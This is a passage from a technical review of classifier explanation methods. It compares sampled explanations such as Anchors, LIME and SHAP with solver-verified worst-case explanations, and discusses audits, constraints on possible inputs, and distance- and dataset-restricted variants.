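The averages near zero mean that many anchors were empty rules. Fernandes and Rocha point out that on unbalanced data such as Credit Card, the empty rule can pass because more than 95 percent of inputs get the same prediction. It satisfies the definition of an average-case explanation, but a reader learns from it only that the prediction is common. A worst-case explanation can be empty only if the classifier always returns the same class.

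The zeros in the MNIST figures probably have a different cause, failed searches. Anchors returned an empty rule for every image on which the model abstained. An empty rule would mean that the model abstains on nearly all the test images, but it abstained on only 7 percent of them. Fernandes and Rocha also report that sampling often falls back on trivial rules when there are many features.

They did not measure how often the anchors failed, so the experiment doesn't show how much less reliable the shorter lists are. Explanation length also depends heavily on the classifier. On Spambase, the linear model's worst-case explanations were on average more than twice as long as those that Chagas and colleagues computed for the positive class of their boosted trees.

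### How many features can people use?

Papers that argue for short explanations often cite psychologist George Miller's 1956 article on "the magical number seven, plus or minus two", but they draw different limits from it. Subercaseaux and colleagues take it to mean that more than nine features are probably too many. Bounia and Koriche take it as a limit on reasoning about elements that interact. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) cites it for the number of items people can hold in short-term memory, and cites later work for a limit of four or five interacting variables.

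Neither limit applies directly to a list of fixed features. A reader with the list on a screen doesn't have to memorise it, and can check each condition separately without working out how the conditions interact. The limits matter more to someone who wants to remember the explanation or understand why those features are enough together. Subercaseaux and colleagues also cite two experiments on explanations by Narayanan and colleagues (2018) and Lage and colleagues (2019) as evidence that explanations should be small.

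Even a limit of nine features would not rule out worst-case explanations on every dataset. In Fernandes and Rocha's comparison, the smallest explanations average under nine features on five of the ten datasets, and Wang and colleagues' average of 4.30 on Adult also meets the stricter limit. The argument for exceptions is much stronger for Sonar, with 42 features, or for images.

Short explanations also apply to more inputs. In the thousand-feature model, feature 1 equals 1 in half of all possible inputs, but only one input in 2²⁵¹ matches a given worst-case explanation, so a reader would almost certainly never see another match. Even short rules can apply to few inputs. In simulations by Ribeiro and colleagues, the average anchor applied to between 1.1 and 28.6 percent of test inputs, depending on the dataset and model.

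The usefulness of an explanation depends on more than its length. Koriche and colleagues give the example of a loan with an 8 percent interest rate. A low debt ratio lowers the rate by 3 points and a short credit history raises it by 11. A list of the two features would leave out the size and direction of each effect.

### The Anchors user study

The 26 students in Ribeiro and colleagues' study also worked with two tabular datasets, Adult and a set of records about released prisoners. They looked at ten predictions without explanations, then tried to predict the model's output for ten random test cases. The researchers asked them to answer only when very confident. The students repeated the task after seeing one explanation and again after seeing a second. Each student saw anchors for one dataset and LIME explanations for the other. Each cell gives the share of cases answered, the share of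 those answers that were right, and the average time per prediction.

| Explanations seen | Adult | Released prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| none | 79.6%; 54.8%; 29.8 s | 63.5%; 83.1%; 35.7 s |
| one from LIME | 89.2%; 68.3%; 28.5 s | 55.4%; 98.1%; 24.6 s |
| one anchor | 43.1%; 100.0%; 13.0 s | 24.6%; 97.8%; 14.4 s |
| two from LIME | 78.5%; 89.9%; 37.8 s | 63.1%; 72.9%; 24.4 s |
| two anchors | 62.3%; 87.4%; 10.5 s | 45.4%; 95.8%; 19.2 s |

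As with the questions about an image, students shown anchors made few mistakes but left many cases unanswered. They also answered faster, and 21 of the 26 preferred anchors. On Adult, students shown one anchor answered about 43 percent of all cases correctly and none incorrectly. When shown one LIME explanation, they answered about 61 percent correctly and 28 percent incorrectly. Anchors are therefore better where a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer.

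The study doesn't test whether shorter explanations are better, because the explanations it compared were similar in length. LIME explanations had at most five terms, and anchors had one to five. The anchors' advantage more likely comes from their form, since a reader has to add up weights to use a LIME explanation.

*Minimalistic Explanations* (2019) reports a pilot study of anchors for images. Participants identified the original object more accurately and easily when the anchor explained the correct label, so a few patches of an image can be enough for a person. They trusted anchors made by people more than those made by the program. The paper also warns that anchors can communicate very few of the reasons for a decision.

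No study appears to have tested worst-case against average-case explanations on human readers. Such a study would have to weigh extra answers against extra mistakes, as the five-feature model illustrates. A reader who learns that features 1 and 3 are enough for a "yes" and applies this to all eight completions will be right on seven. A reader who learns that features 1, 3 and 4 are enough can answer for only four of the eight, but will be right on all four. The shorter explanation gives three more right answers and one wrong one. If all eight inputs are equally likely, it is better only when one mistake does less harm than three right answers do good.

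## How often do sampled explanations fail when every free value is checked?

In 2019, Ignatiev and colleagues used a solver to look for counterexamples to Anchors rules on five datasets. The share of rules with a counterexample ranged from 3 percent on one dataset to 99.7 percent on another. These figures measure how often a sampled explanation fails the worst-case standard, not how often Anchors misses its own guarantee, which allows exceptions.

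### The 2019 audit

Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees, with 50 trees per class and a depth of three, on 80 percent of each dataset, then ran Anchors and LIME on every distinct row. Ribeiro and colleagues had used three of the five datasets to present Anchors: loans from the Lending Club website, the recidivism data on people released from North Carolina prisons, and Adult. The other two were COMPAS and a set of German credit records.

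Testing an explanation took one solver call. If the solver proved that no counterexample existed, the researchers checked whether the explanation contained a redundant feature, one they could drop without losing the guarantee.

| Dataset | Instances | Anchors: counterexample | LIME: counterexample | Anchors: redundant feature | LIME: redundant feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5,579 | 80.5% | 61.3% | 1.6% | 7.9% |
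| Lending | 4,414 | 3.0% | 24.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 99.4% | 94.1% | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| COMPAS | 778 | 84.4% | 71.9% | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| German | 1,000 | 99.7% | 85.3% | 0.2% | 14.6% |

The remaining explanations were subset-minimal worst-case explanations. Anchors found one for 97 percent of the lending instances but only 0.1 percent of the German ones.

LIME has fewer counterexamples than Anchors on four of the five datasets, but the comparison favors LIME. LIME needs a target length as input, and for each instance the researchers supplied the length of a subset-minimal worst-case explanation that their solver had already found. An ordinary user would not have this number. It also made LIME's lists longer than the anchors, with an average of 4.2 features against 2.8 on Adult, for example. Fixing more features leaves fewer ways for the prediction to change, so the figures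 don't show that LIME chooses better features.

The redundant features in LIME's lists also show that the solver's explanations were not always the shortest possible. Each list was as long as the solver's explanation for the same instance, so if a list was valid and contained a redundant feature, there was a shorter worst-case explanation than the one the deletion loop had found. This happened for a fifth of the COMPAS instances.

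### Lengths before and after repair

Ignatiev and colleagues also repaired the rules that failed. Their program ran the deletion loop and tried to free the rule's own features last, so it tended to keep them. The table compares the average length of the anchors before and after repair, or before and after shortening if the anchor was valid but too long. The last column gives the smallest worst-case explanations, which the program computed from scratch when an anchor had failed.

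| Dataset (features) | Anchors | After repair or shortening | Smallest worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (12) | 2.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Lending (9) | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism (15) | 3.3 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| COMPAS (11) | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| German (21) | 2.2 | 9.0 | 6.3 |

A rule with fewer features than the smallest worst-case explanation must have a counterexample. This probably explains much of the difference between datasets. On the lending data, one or two features usually determine the prediction, and Anchors usually found them. On the German data, the average anchor would have to be almost three times as long to rule out every exception.

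Because repair keeps the features of a failed rule, the repaired explanations for the German data are 2.7 features longer on average than the smallest ones. But repair took about 8 seconds per instance, while finding a smallest explanation took about 63. Testing a rule without repairing it took 1.3 seconds on the German data and less than 0.2 seconds on the other four datasets.

Sampling can also produce rules that are far too long. *Logic-based Explanations for Linear Support Vector Classifiers with Reject Option* (Rocha Filho, Rocha and colleagues, 2024) compares Anchors with worst-case explanations of linear models that may abstain. For one class of a wine dataset with 13 features, the anchors fixed 12.98 features on average, while the worst-case explanations gave a full guarantee with 7.44. For the other class, the anchors averaged 2.80 features and the worst-case explanations 7.04. The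 researchers did not count how many of the short anchors had counterexamples.

### The pit viper and the toad

The animal classifier in the 2019 paper is small enough to show how a rule fails. It has one tree for each of seven classes, and each tree makes a single yes-or-no test. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

| Class | Question | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
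| Amphibian | tail? | −0.0547 | 0.0079 |
| Bird | feathers? | 0.2853 | −0.0547 |
| Bug | six legs? | 0.1842 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | fins? | 0.1946 | −0.0549 |
| Invertebrate | backbone? | −0.0550 | 0.1088 |
| Mammal | milk? | 0.3615 | −0.0537 |
| Reptile | venomous? | 0.0290 | −0.0445 |

The pit viper is venomous, so "reptile" scores 0.0290, every other class scores below zero, and the model predicts "reptile". The Anchors rule for this prediction fixes hair, milk, teeth and fins at the viper's values. The toad in the same dataset also meets the rule, but it has no tail and isn't venomous. "Amphibian" therefore scores 0.0079, "reptile" scores −0.0445, and the model classifies the toad as an amphibian.

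Two of the rule's four conditions have no effect because the model doesn't use hair or teeth. The other two, on milk and fins, rule out only "mammal" and "fish". The model then returns "reptile" only if the animal has no feathers, doesn't have six legs, has a backbone, and has a tail or venom. If the answers to these five remaining tests are independent and equally likely to be yes or no, the rule has a precision of 3/32.

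Ignatiev and colleagues give the condition on teeth as "not toothed" where they introduce the rule and as "toothed" where they repair it. The solver returns the same result either way. But if the rule requires an animal to have no teeth, every bird also meets it, so the exceptions would include all birds as well as the toad.

The repaired explanation has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. Changing any one of the first five can flip the prediction by itself, so every worst-case explanation must include all five. The sixth can be either the tail or the venom, because the model returns "amphibian" only when both are missing. Fixing the venom guarantees that "reptile" leads the next class by at least 0.0211, compared with a minimum of 0.0092 when the tail is fixed.

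### Counterexamples and missed guarantees

A counterexample to a rule doesn't contradict what Ribeiro and colleagues claimed. They call anchors local conditions and put the word "sufficient" in quotation marks. *MAnchors* (2025) presents a faster version of the method with the same two-part guarantee. This guarantee limits exceptions but doesn't rule them out, and LIME's developers promised even less.

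Under the guarantee, a rule's true precision should fall below the threshold in only a small share of runs. If this happens often, the method doesn't work as its developers said it would.

The two tests can give very different results on the five-feature model. Suppose that in the data, features 2 and 4 are each 1 in 80 percent of rows, feature 5 is 1 in half of them, and the three are independent. If an explanation fixes features 1 and 3, the only counterexample has probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02. The precision is therefore 0.98, and the rule should pass at a threshold of 0.95. A solver would also be correct to reject the rule, because a counterexample exists, and 0.875 would be the correct precision if all eight completions were weighted equally.

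The share of rules with a counterexample is also a poor measure of how common the exceptions are. A German rule that fixes two of the 21 features leaves 19 free, which gives at least 524,288 completions. Even if the prediction held for 99.999 percent of them, at least five would be counterexamples, and the audit would count the rule as a failure, just as it would count a rule that was wrong half the time.

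The audit is still useful to anyone who reads an anchor as a strict rule, which is easy to do when it is written as "if these conditions hold, the prediction is reptile". The 99.7 percent figure shows that this reading is almost always wrong for the German data.

### Counting the exceptions

A companion study, *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, 2019), measured precision instead of looking for a single exception. It used binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal signals are all 1 or −1, so the whole network can be written as a logical formula. Adding an anchor's conditions to the formula leaves only the completions of that anchor. An approximate model counter then estimates how many completions there are and how many keep the predicted class. The precision is the second number divided by the first.

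The networks had about 25 neurons per layer. The researchers computed anchors for 300 random test inputs from each of three datasets, with a threshold of 0.95. The average reported precision was above 0.99 on all three. The table gives the average gap between the reported and the counted precision, first over all completions and then over those that differ from the instance in at most half of the free features.

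| Dataset | Network's accuracy | Gap, all completions | Gap, nearby completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Recidivism | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Lending | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

If Anchors' figure was always the higher one, the average anchor for Adult kept the prediction in about 65 percent of completions. A user who expects 99 percent would be misled if all completions were equally likely.

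At the settings used, the counter's formal guarantee is only that each count is within a factor of 1.8 of the truth with a probability of at least 0.8, so a ratio of two counts could be off by a factor of more than three. Narodytska and colleagues rely instead on earlier tests, in which the typical error was about 4 percent, too small to explain a gap of 0.34.

Chance in Anchors' sampling can't explain the discrepancy either. A rule with a precision of 0.65 under the distribution Anchors samples from would have about a 0.2 percent chance of keeping the prediction in at least 19 of 20 draws, and almost no chance of keeping it in at least 95 of 100. The discrepancy probably arises because the counter gives every completion the same weight, while Anchors copies the free values from rows of a dataset, so common values come up more often.

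Narodytska and colleagues conclude that Anchors' estimates are "unrealistically high" on several datasets. The estimates are too high if all completions are weighted equally, but Anchors' guarantee concerns a different distribution, so this doesn't show that Anchors missed it. They note that ordinary random sampling could efficiently measure the precision over all completions, so Anchors would probably have reported much lower precisions for the same rules if it had drawn its variants uniformly.

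Recidivism had more rules with counterexamples than Adult in one study, but a smaller gap in precision in the other. The studies used different models, so this comparison is rough, but it fits the point that having any exceptions and having many are separate problems.

### The defence of sampling

The main defence of sampled explanations is that people use classifiers on inputs that occur, not on all combinations of values. Rules can have the high average precision that Ribeiro and colleagues reported on real test data even if nearly every recidivism rule has a counterexample, as long as the counterexamples are rare in practice. Some counterexamples may be impossible inputs, which a later audit excludes.

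But this defence only partly supports Anchors. The program mixes values from different rows, so it also tests combinations that never occur, and its stated precision describes neither the real population nor the full feature space. Precision can fall sharply under a different distribution, even one derived from the data. For example, anchors for handwritten digits had an average precision of 0.66 under Wang and colleagues' learned distribution.

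Sampling also works on models that these audits can't handle. Ribeiro and colleagues designed Anchors for any classifier that a program can run, while both 2019 studies needed small models in logical form. For a large model available only through a web service, a sampled explanation may be the only practical option.

A fair test of Anchors' guarantee would re-estimate each finished rule's precision on new samples from the program's own perturbation distribution. This would not require a solver, but neither 2019 study did it.

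### Overlap with worst-case explanations

In 2020, Marques-Silva and colleagues compared Anchors with worst-case explanations in a third way, using naive Bayes classifiers. They listed all the subset-minimal worst-case explanations of each prediction and counted how often each feature appeared in them. For an anchor with k features, they took the k most common features, plus any tied with the kth, and counted how many of these the anchor contained. They did this for the Adult and Spambase datasets, using only instances for which the program could finish the list.

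Most anchors overlapped substantially with the common features, but more than 2,000 had no overlap at all. The researchers also tested SHAP, a method that gives each feature an importance score, by comparing its top five features with the five most common ones. The two sets also matched well for most instances but had no features in common for some.

Marques-Silva and colleagues suggest that an anchor with no overlap is less trustworthy. They call this measure a heuristic, and it can mislead in both directions. In the five-feature model, for example, features 1 and 3 appear most often in the worst-case explanations for the instance (1, 1, 0, 1, 0). A rule that fixes only these two features has full overlap but still has a counterexample.

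A valid rule can also have no overlap. Suppose five features are worth 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 points when present, a "yes" needs 6 points, and all five are present. The smallest worst-case explanation consists of the two 3-point features. Seven other minimal explanations have three features each, and across all eight, every 2-point feature appears more often than either 3-point feature. An anchor consisting of the two 3-point features would therefore score zero for overlap, even though it is the smallest explanation.

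The comparison therefore shows that Anchors often picks different features from the ones that recur in worst-case explanations. It doesn't count counterexamples or measure precision, so it can't show how often the anchors fail.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

The 2019 and 2020 studies used small models and the software of that time. More recent work still finds failures, though no audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the full solver test on Anchors rules.

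In July 2025, *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* reported a test that needs no access to the classifier's structure. The researchers generated anchors for the validation data of the Adult, lending and recidivism datasets, using four types of model for each. A solver then searched for pairs of rules that predict different classes but can apply to the same input. At least one rule in such a pair must have a counterexample.

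Across the twelve combinations of dataset and model, between 0.25 and 9.38 percent of the pairs with different predictions conflicted. These percentages can't be compared directly with those from 2019, because one faulty rule can conflict with many others and a rule with a counterexample may conflict with none. For boosted trees on the recidivism data, only 0.31 percent of these pairs conflicted, although the solver had found counterexamples to 99.4 percent of the rules for a similar model in 2019.

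In the lending results, logistic regression had by far the highest percentage of conflicting pairs, although its test accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of the best model's. This fits poorly with the paper's suggestion that anchors are more reliable for more accurate models.

*Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) tested Anchors on networks that predict the next step in a process, such as a loan application. Anchors had 600 seconds for each prediction. The researchers then checked each rule by drawing values for the free features from a uniform distribution.

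| Event log | Predictions with a rule in time | Rules that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Helpdesk tickets | 95.3% | 16.5% |
| Loan applications | 25.6% | 16.2% |
| Incidents at Volvo IT | 4.3% | 52.2% |
| Loan offers | 100% | 8.8% |

Any rule that failed this check has a counterexample, but a rule that passed may also have one that the draws missed. Some failures may come from impossible inputs, because an anchor can leave an event's position free, and changing that position can put events out of order. The researchers avoided this problem in their own method by always fixing the positions. Their networks, which they trained to produce an explanation along with each prediction, passed in 41 to 81 percent of cases, depending on the event log and the training settings.

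*ReasonX* (February 2026) compared Anchors with a system that approximates the classifier by a decision tree and takes its rules from the tree. Over 100 test instances, the anchors were shorter on average but less precise, and they applied to fewer inputs. Part of the difference may come from which instances each method explained, because Anchors always returned a rule, while the other system could return none when its tree was not confident enough.

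The closest recent counterpart to the 2019 audit is a February 2026 experiment by Bassan and colleagues on neural additive models. A verifier could not confirm most of the explanations built from evenly spaced test values. The free features in this experiment could move only a limited distance from the instance, so restricting the check to nearby inputs doesn't necessarily remove the counterexamples.

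## What if the worst case is an input that never occurs?

A solver may reject an explanation because of an input that will never occur, such as a pregnant man. The 2019 audit counted such inputs like any others. Whether that is fair depends on which inputs the definition of an explanation treats as possible. This choice is easy to confuse with the choice between worst case and average case, which is whether the prediction must hold for all possible inputs or only for a stated share of them. The table classifies the main methods by both choices.

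| Inputs that count | Prediction must hold for all | Prediction must hold for a stated share |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feature space | ordinary worst-case explanations | precision with equally likely completions |
| Inputs that obey known rules | explanations under constraints | sampling under constraints |
| Inputs near the instance | distance-restricted explanations | precision over nearby completions |
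| Rows of a dataset | dataset-based explanations | precision on test data |
| Random mixtures of dataset rows | none in common use | Anchors |

If P is the set of inputs that can occur, a worst-case explanation over P is defined in the ordinary way, except that P replaces the feature space 𝔽. Restricting 𝔽 to P can only remove counterexamples, so every ordinary worst-case explanation also holds over P. An explanation that holds over P may not hold over 𝔽, because inputs outside P can be counterexamples.

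### A rule and a frequency in the five-feature model

When features 1 and 3 are fixed, the only counterexample is (1, 0, 0, 0, 1), in which feature 5 is on and feature 4 is off. Suppose that feature 5 can be on only when feature 4 is on, just as only people who own a car can own a red car. This rule makes two of the eight completions impossible, including the counterexample. The other six score at least 5, so {1, 3} becomes a worst-case explanation. It has one fewer feature than {1, 3, 4}, but its worst-case score is exactly 5, compared with 6 for the larger set.

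Now suppose that no such rule exists and that the counterexample makes up 60 percent of the inputs in which feature 1 is on and feature 3 is off. The precision of {1, 3} is then 0.40. Drawing the free features uniformly would give an estimate of about 7/8 with or without the rule. That estimate is too low when the rule holds, since the precision is then 1, and more than twice the true value when the counterexample is this common.

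### Stated constraints

The most direct way to exclude impossible inputs is to ask someone who knows the subject which inputs can't occur. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, treat these inputs as "don't care" cases, a term from circuit design for inputs whose output doesn't matter, so they never count as counterexamples. If doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, the explanation "drug A and not drug B" shrinks to "drug A".

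In another of their examples, a company uses a classifier to choose graduates for interviews based on which of four courses they took. One selected graduate took only logic and knowledge representation. Over the whole feature space, the explanation for this selection needs both courses. But the university requires students to take AI or logic before knowledge representation, and probability before AI. Under these rules, the classifier selects every graduate who took knowledge representation, so that course alone is enough to explain the selection.

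Gorji and Rubin prove that constraints never lengthen the shortest explanation, but a shorter explanation can apply to fewer cases. They trained a decision tree on data from a trial of patients with head injuries, in which seven yes-or-no features record a patient's age group. Exactly one of the seven must be "yes". Without this constraint, the explanation for one patient had four conditions: not in age group 6, not in age group 7, and particular results for movement and pupils. With the constraint, three conditions were enough, because "in age group 1" could replace the two on age. But the longer explanation also covers patients in groups 2 to 5. Gorji and Rubin return both explanations, because they see no general reason to prefer a shorter explanation to one that covers more cases.

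When impossible inputs counted as counterexamples, the explanation for the same patient had to give the values of all 25 features that encode categories, because changing any one of them alone produces an impossible input.

### Explanations that rely on the constraint alone

Constraints can also allow explanations that have little to do with how the classifier works. Suppose a classifier returns "yes" exactly when feature 4 is on. If feature 5 can be on only when feature 4 is, then the classifier returns "yes" whenever feature 5 is on, even though it ignores feature 5. Cooper and Amgoud, in *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints*, call such explanations superfluous.

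Yu and colleagues give an even odder example in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*. A classifier returns 1 when at least two of three features are 1, and the third feature can be 0 only if the other two are 1. For the input (1, 1, 0), the third feature being 0 is a complete explanation, even though a 0 can only count against the prediction.

Gorji and Rubin's tic-tac-toe example has the same problem. Player X has completed the top row, and a decision tree predicts that X won. If the constraints include the rule that players take turns, one valid explanation is that three particular squares are empty and one corner holds an O. It doesn't mention the row of Xs. Adding the rules of play also raises the number of explanations for this board from 8 to 46.

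The number of superfluous explanations can grow much faster. Cooper and Amgoud describe a classifier that returns the value of its last feature, which the constraints force to be 1 if roughly half or more of the other features are 1, and 0 otherwise. With 21 features, any ten of the first twenty then explain a prediction of 1. This gives 184,756 superfluous explanations besides the obvious one, which is the last feature alone.

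To fix this, they compare the coverage of explanations, meaning the set of possible inputs to which each one applies. They discard an explanation if another valid one covers all the same possible inputs and more. In the example with 21 features, this leaves only the last feature. For the patient with a head injury, this test would reject the three-condition list in favour of the broader one.

A program can test an ordinary explanation by searching once for a counterexample, but to test coverage it must also show that every broader list of conditions has a possible counterexample, which puts one search inside another. Cooper and Amgoud prove that the coverage test belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be harder than the ordinary test's class.

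None of these explanations is guaranteed to hold for inputs that break the constraints, so if a constraint is wrong, an explanation can fail on a real case. Research on the subject remains sparse. In November 2026, the only work on background knowledge that Ignatiev and colleagues cited was by Gorji and Rubin, by Cooper and Amgoud, and by Yu and colleagues.

### Rules extracted from data

Experts rarely write down every constraint, so Yu and colleagues extract them from the training data. Their program removes the class column, chooses a value of one feature and looks for rules that predict this value without exception in the data. For example, it might find from census records that every husband is married. The solver then ignores all inputs that break a rule.

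They tested this on 62 versions of 24 public datasets, using decision lists (ordered if-then statements), boosted trees and binarized neural networks. The table gives the average length of the smallest worst-case explanation for four datasets, before and after the solver used the rules.

| Dataset | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 7.46 → 3.65 | 5.02 → 2.84 | 7.51 → 3.00 |
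| COMPAS | 5.65 → 3.74 | 3.91 → 3.09 | 4.40 → 2.79 |
| Lending | 5.30 → 4.30 | 1.99 → 1.80 | 4.36 → 2.49 |
| Recidivism | 9.51 → 5.58 | 6.04 → 4.04 | 7.01 → 4.01 |

On Adult, explanations of the boosted trees' predictions average 2.84 features, almost the same as the 2.8 for anchors in the 2019 audit. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, but it suggests that much of the extra length of worst-case explanations may come from covering inputs that never occur rather than from allowing no exceptions.

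Contrastive explanations become longer instead. For boosted trees on Adult, the average size of the smallest one grew from 1.10 features to 2.13, because changing a single feature often produces an input that breaks a rule. In the five-feature model, {4} is no longer a contrastive explanation if feature 5 requires feature 4, since turning off feature 4 alone gives an impossible input.

This approach can fail because a rule without exceptions in the training data may have exceptions elsewhere. Yu and colleagues illustrate their method with six census records and derive the rule that a man who lives outside a family is separated. The rule lets them remove marital status from an explanation, which shortens it from three features to two. But a married man may live apart from his family, and the classifier in the example gives him a different prediction, so the shorter explanation is false for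 him.

The average rule was about 99 percent accurate on held-out data, but the program extracted about 2,000 rules per dataset. If each rule fails on 1 percent of new rows, a new row breaks about 20 rules on average, although a few unusual rows may account for most of the failures. The solver treats any row that breaks even one rule as impossible, so it can exclude rows that do occur.

Yu and colleagues partly address this by identifying the rules that each explanation needs. Their program tries removing each rule in turn and keeps it only if the explanation would fail without it. A reader can then judge a few rules instead of 2,000.

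### A new audit of LIME, SHAP and Anchors

Yu and colleagues also used the rules to repeat the earlier audits of sampled explanations. The table shows the percentage of explanations with no counterexample, first over the whole feature space and then over only the inputs that obey the rules.

| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6 → 31 | 38 → 61 | 8 → 48 |
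| SHAP | 49 → 92 | 73 → 94 | 59 → 95 |
| Anchors | 24 → 74 | 14 → 73 | 7 → 70 |

For boosted trees, the share of anchors with a counterexample fell from 86 to 27 percent. Roughly two thirds of the anchors that failed the ordinary test therefore failed only because of inputs that break a rule. The 27 percent of anchors that still fail have counterexamples consistent with everything the program learned from the data.

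These figures could be wrong in either direction. Rules that exclude real inputs make the methods look better than they are, while impossible inputs that no rule excludes make them look worse. The comparison between methods also favours SHAP and LIME, because the researchers counted every feature whose weight supported the prediction. Most of the valid lists contained unnecessary features.

### A maximum distance from the instance

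Another approach is to consider only inputs close to the instance. In *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) define a distance-restricted explanation in the same way as an ordinary one, except that the prediction only has to hold for completions within distance ε of the instance.

In their example, three features can take any real value, and the class is 1 when x₁ is between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃. The instance is (1, 1, 1). If the features can change by any amount, an explanation must fix all three. If the changes can add up to at most 1, fixing x₁ is enough, because x₂ + x₃ can then reach only 3, while 4x₁ stays at 4.

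The main advantage of checking only nearby inputs is speed, because software that searches for adversarial examples can do it. Huang and Marques-Silva explained predictions of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. Earlier exact methods could handle only about 20 neurons. Marques-Silva describes this as giving up an explanation's global validity in exchange for a local guarantee.

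The explanation depends heavily on the limit. *VeriX* (2022), which introduced the predecessor of VERIX+, shows this for an image of a handwritten 0. As the limit on the change to each pixel falls from 100 percent to 10 and then 5, more pixels become free. At 1 percent, all of them are free and the explanation is empty, which means only that no change of that size can flip the prediction.

In their main experiments, Boumazouza and colleagues set the limit at 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs. They averaged only over images for which some change within the limit could flip the prediction, so their average of 224 fixed pixels for one digit network leaves out the images with empty explanations. The guarantee covers only changes to the other 560 pixels within the 0.05 limit, which is much weaker than a guarantee that those pixels could take any values.

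Inputs near the instance aren't necessarily realistic, either. Suppose distance is the number of changed features. The counterexample to {1, 3} in the five-feature model differs from the instance in only one feature, so even the smallest limit keeps it, although the rule about feature 5 would exclude it. With this measure, a limit below the length of the shortest contrastive explanation always gives an empty explanation. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves the link between contrastive explanations and adversarial examples from which this follows, for distances of this kind.

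### Only the rows of a dataset

A program can also check an explanation against a finite list of inputs and ignore all others. Like sampling, this requires only the classifier's output for each input. If the list comes from real cases, every input on it has occurred.

*Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, 2025) gives an example with four binary features and seven rows. The instance is (1, 1, 1, 1), with class 1. Four rows have class 0, and the table shows where each differs from the instance.

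| Row with class 0 | Features that differ from the instance |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1, 2, 4 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 2 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1, 4 |

An explanation must fix at least one of the differing features in each row, so the subset-minimal explanations are {1} and {2, 4}. When Marques-Silva and colleagues add the other nine possible inputs, {2, 4} still holds but {1} fails, because (1, 0, 0, 1) has class 0. The original seven rows aren't enough to tell which of the two will remain valid. Marques-Silva and colleagues call explanations computed from only some of the inputs "optimistic", since new rows can invalidate them but can never make a fixed feature unnecessary.

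Their algorithm is a fast version of the deletion loop. For each row of a different class, it counts the fixed features on which the row differs from the instance. Freeing a feature lowers some of these counts, and the feature stays fixed if any count would reach zero. With m rows and n features, the running time is proportional to mn, while the method that Cooper and Amgoud had outlined takes time proportional to mn².

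Marques-Silva and colleagues tested it on 30 datasets with between 1,000 and more than a million rows. On every dataset, finding one explanation took an average of 71 seconds or less, after an optional preparatory step that took up to 8.7 hours. They explained the labels recorded in the datasets rather than a classifier's predictions, and they did not report explanation lengths.

Another problem is that the experiments treated numbers as matching only if they were exactly equal. If no other applicant in a bank's dataset has the same income, income alone passes the test, because the only matching row is the applicant's own. Grouping incomes into ranges would reduce this problem.

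Unlike ordinary worst-case explanations, those based on a dataset can also contradict each other. In an example from Cooper and Amgoud, a mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs. Both explanations may hold for every animal in the dataset, but they contradict each other for a platypus, which lays eggs and feeds its young milk. A dataset-based explanation is not guaranteed to hold for inputs outside the dataset, such as a new applicant.

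### Unrealistic samples

Sampling can also produce impossible inputs. When a program draws the free features independently, it ignores any dependencies between them. If feature 5 requires feature 4 and the program sets both by fair coin flips, a quarter of its draws are impossible. With ten separate pairs like this, only about 6 percent of draws would satisfy all ten rules. A model can behave differently on unrealistic inputs than on real ones, so a sampled explanation may describe behaviour that no real case would trigger.

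Shrotri, Narodytska and colleagues (2022), in *Constraint-Driven Explanations for Black Box ML Models*, changed LIME so that it draws only inputs that satisfy stated constraints. In their example, a model predicts whether a bank's client will open a term deposit. If the bank has never contacted the client, the time since the last contact must be undefined and the outcome of that contact must be unknown, but ordinary sampling produces inputs that violate these constraints.

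| Sampling | Five most important features |
|---|---|
| without constraints | call duration, housing loan, number of earlier contacts, outcome of last contact, days since last contact |
| with constraints | call duration, days since last contact, housing loan, contacts in this campaign, personal loan |

Three of the five features listed without constraints describe the client's earlier contact with the bank. Adding the constraints leaves only one of those three and makes room for two other features. Shrotri and colleagues point out that a user can't tell from the lists alone which is better, so they also measure how often the linear explanation agrees with the model on inputs that satisfy the constraints.

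Their sampler excludes impossible inputs but gives all possible inputs equal or nearly equal weight, however common or rare they are. In the version of the five-feature model where the counterexample makes up 60 percent of the relevant inputs, no rule excludes any input, so the sampler would still give a precision of 7/8. An accurate precision requires a distribution that reflects how often each input occurs. Such a distribution is harder to obtain than a list of constraints, and it can become outdated even when the constraints stay the same.

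### Reasons to keep unlikely inputs

An input that has never occurred may still occur later. If doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, the condition "not drug B" is redundant in the explanation "drug A and not drug B". If a new guideline then allows the combination, the shorter explanation "drug A" may become false, while the longer one remains valid. This is a strong reason to keep unlikely inputs when a classifier will stay in use for years or move to a new population.

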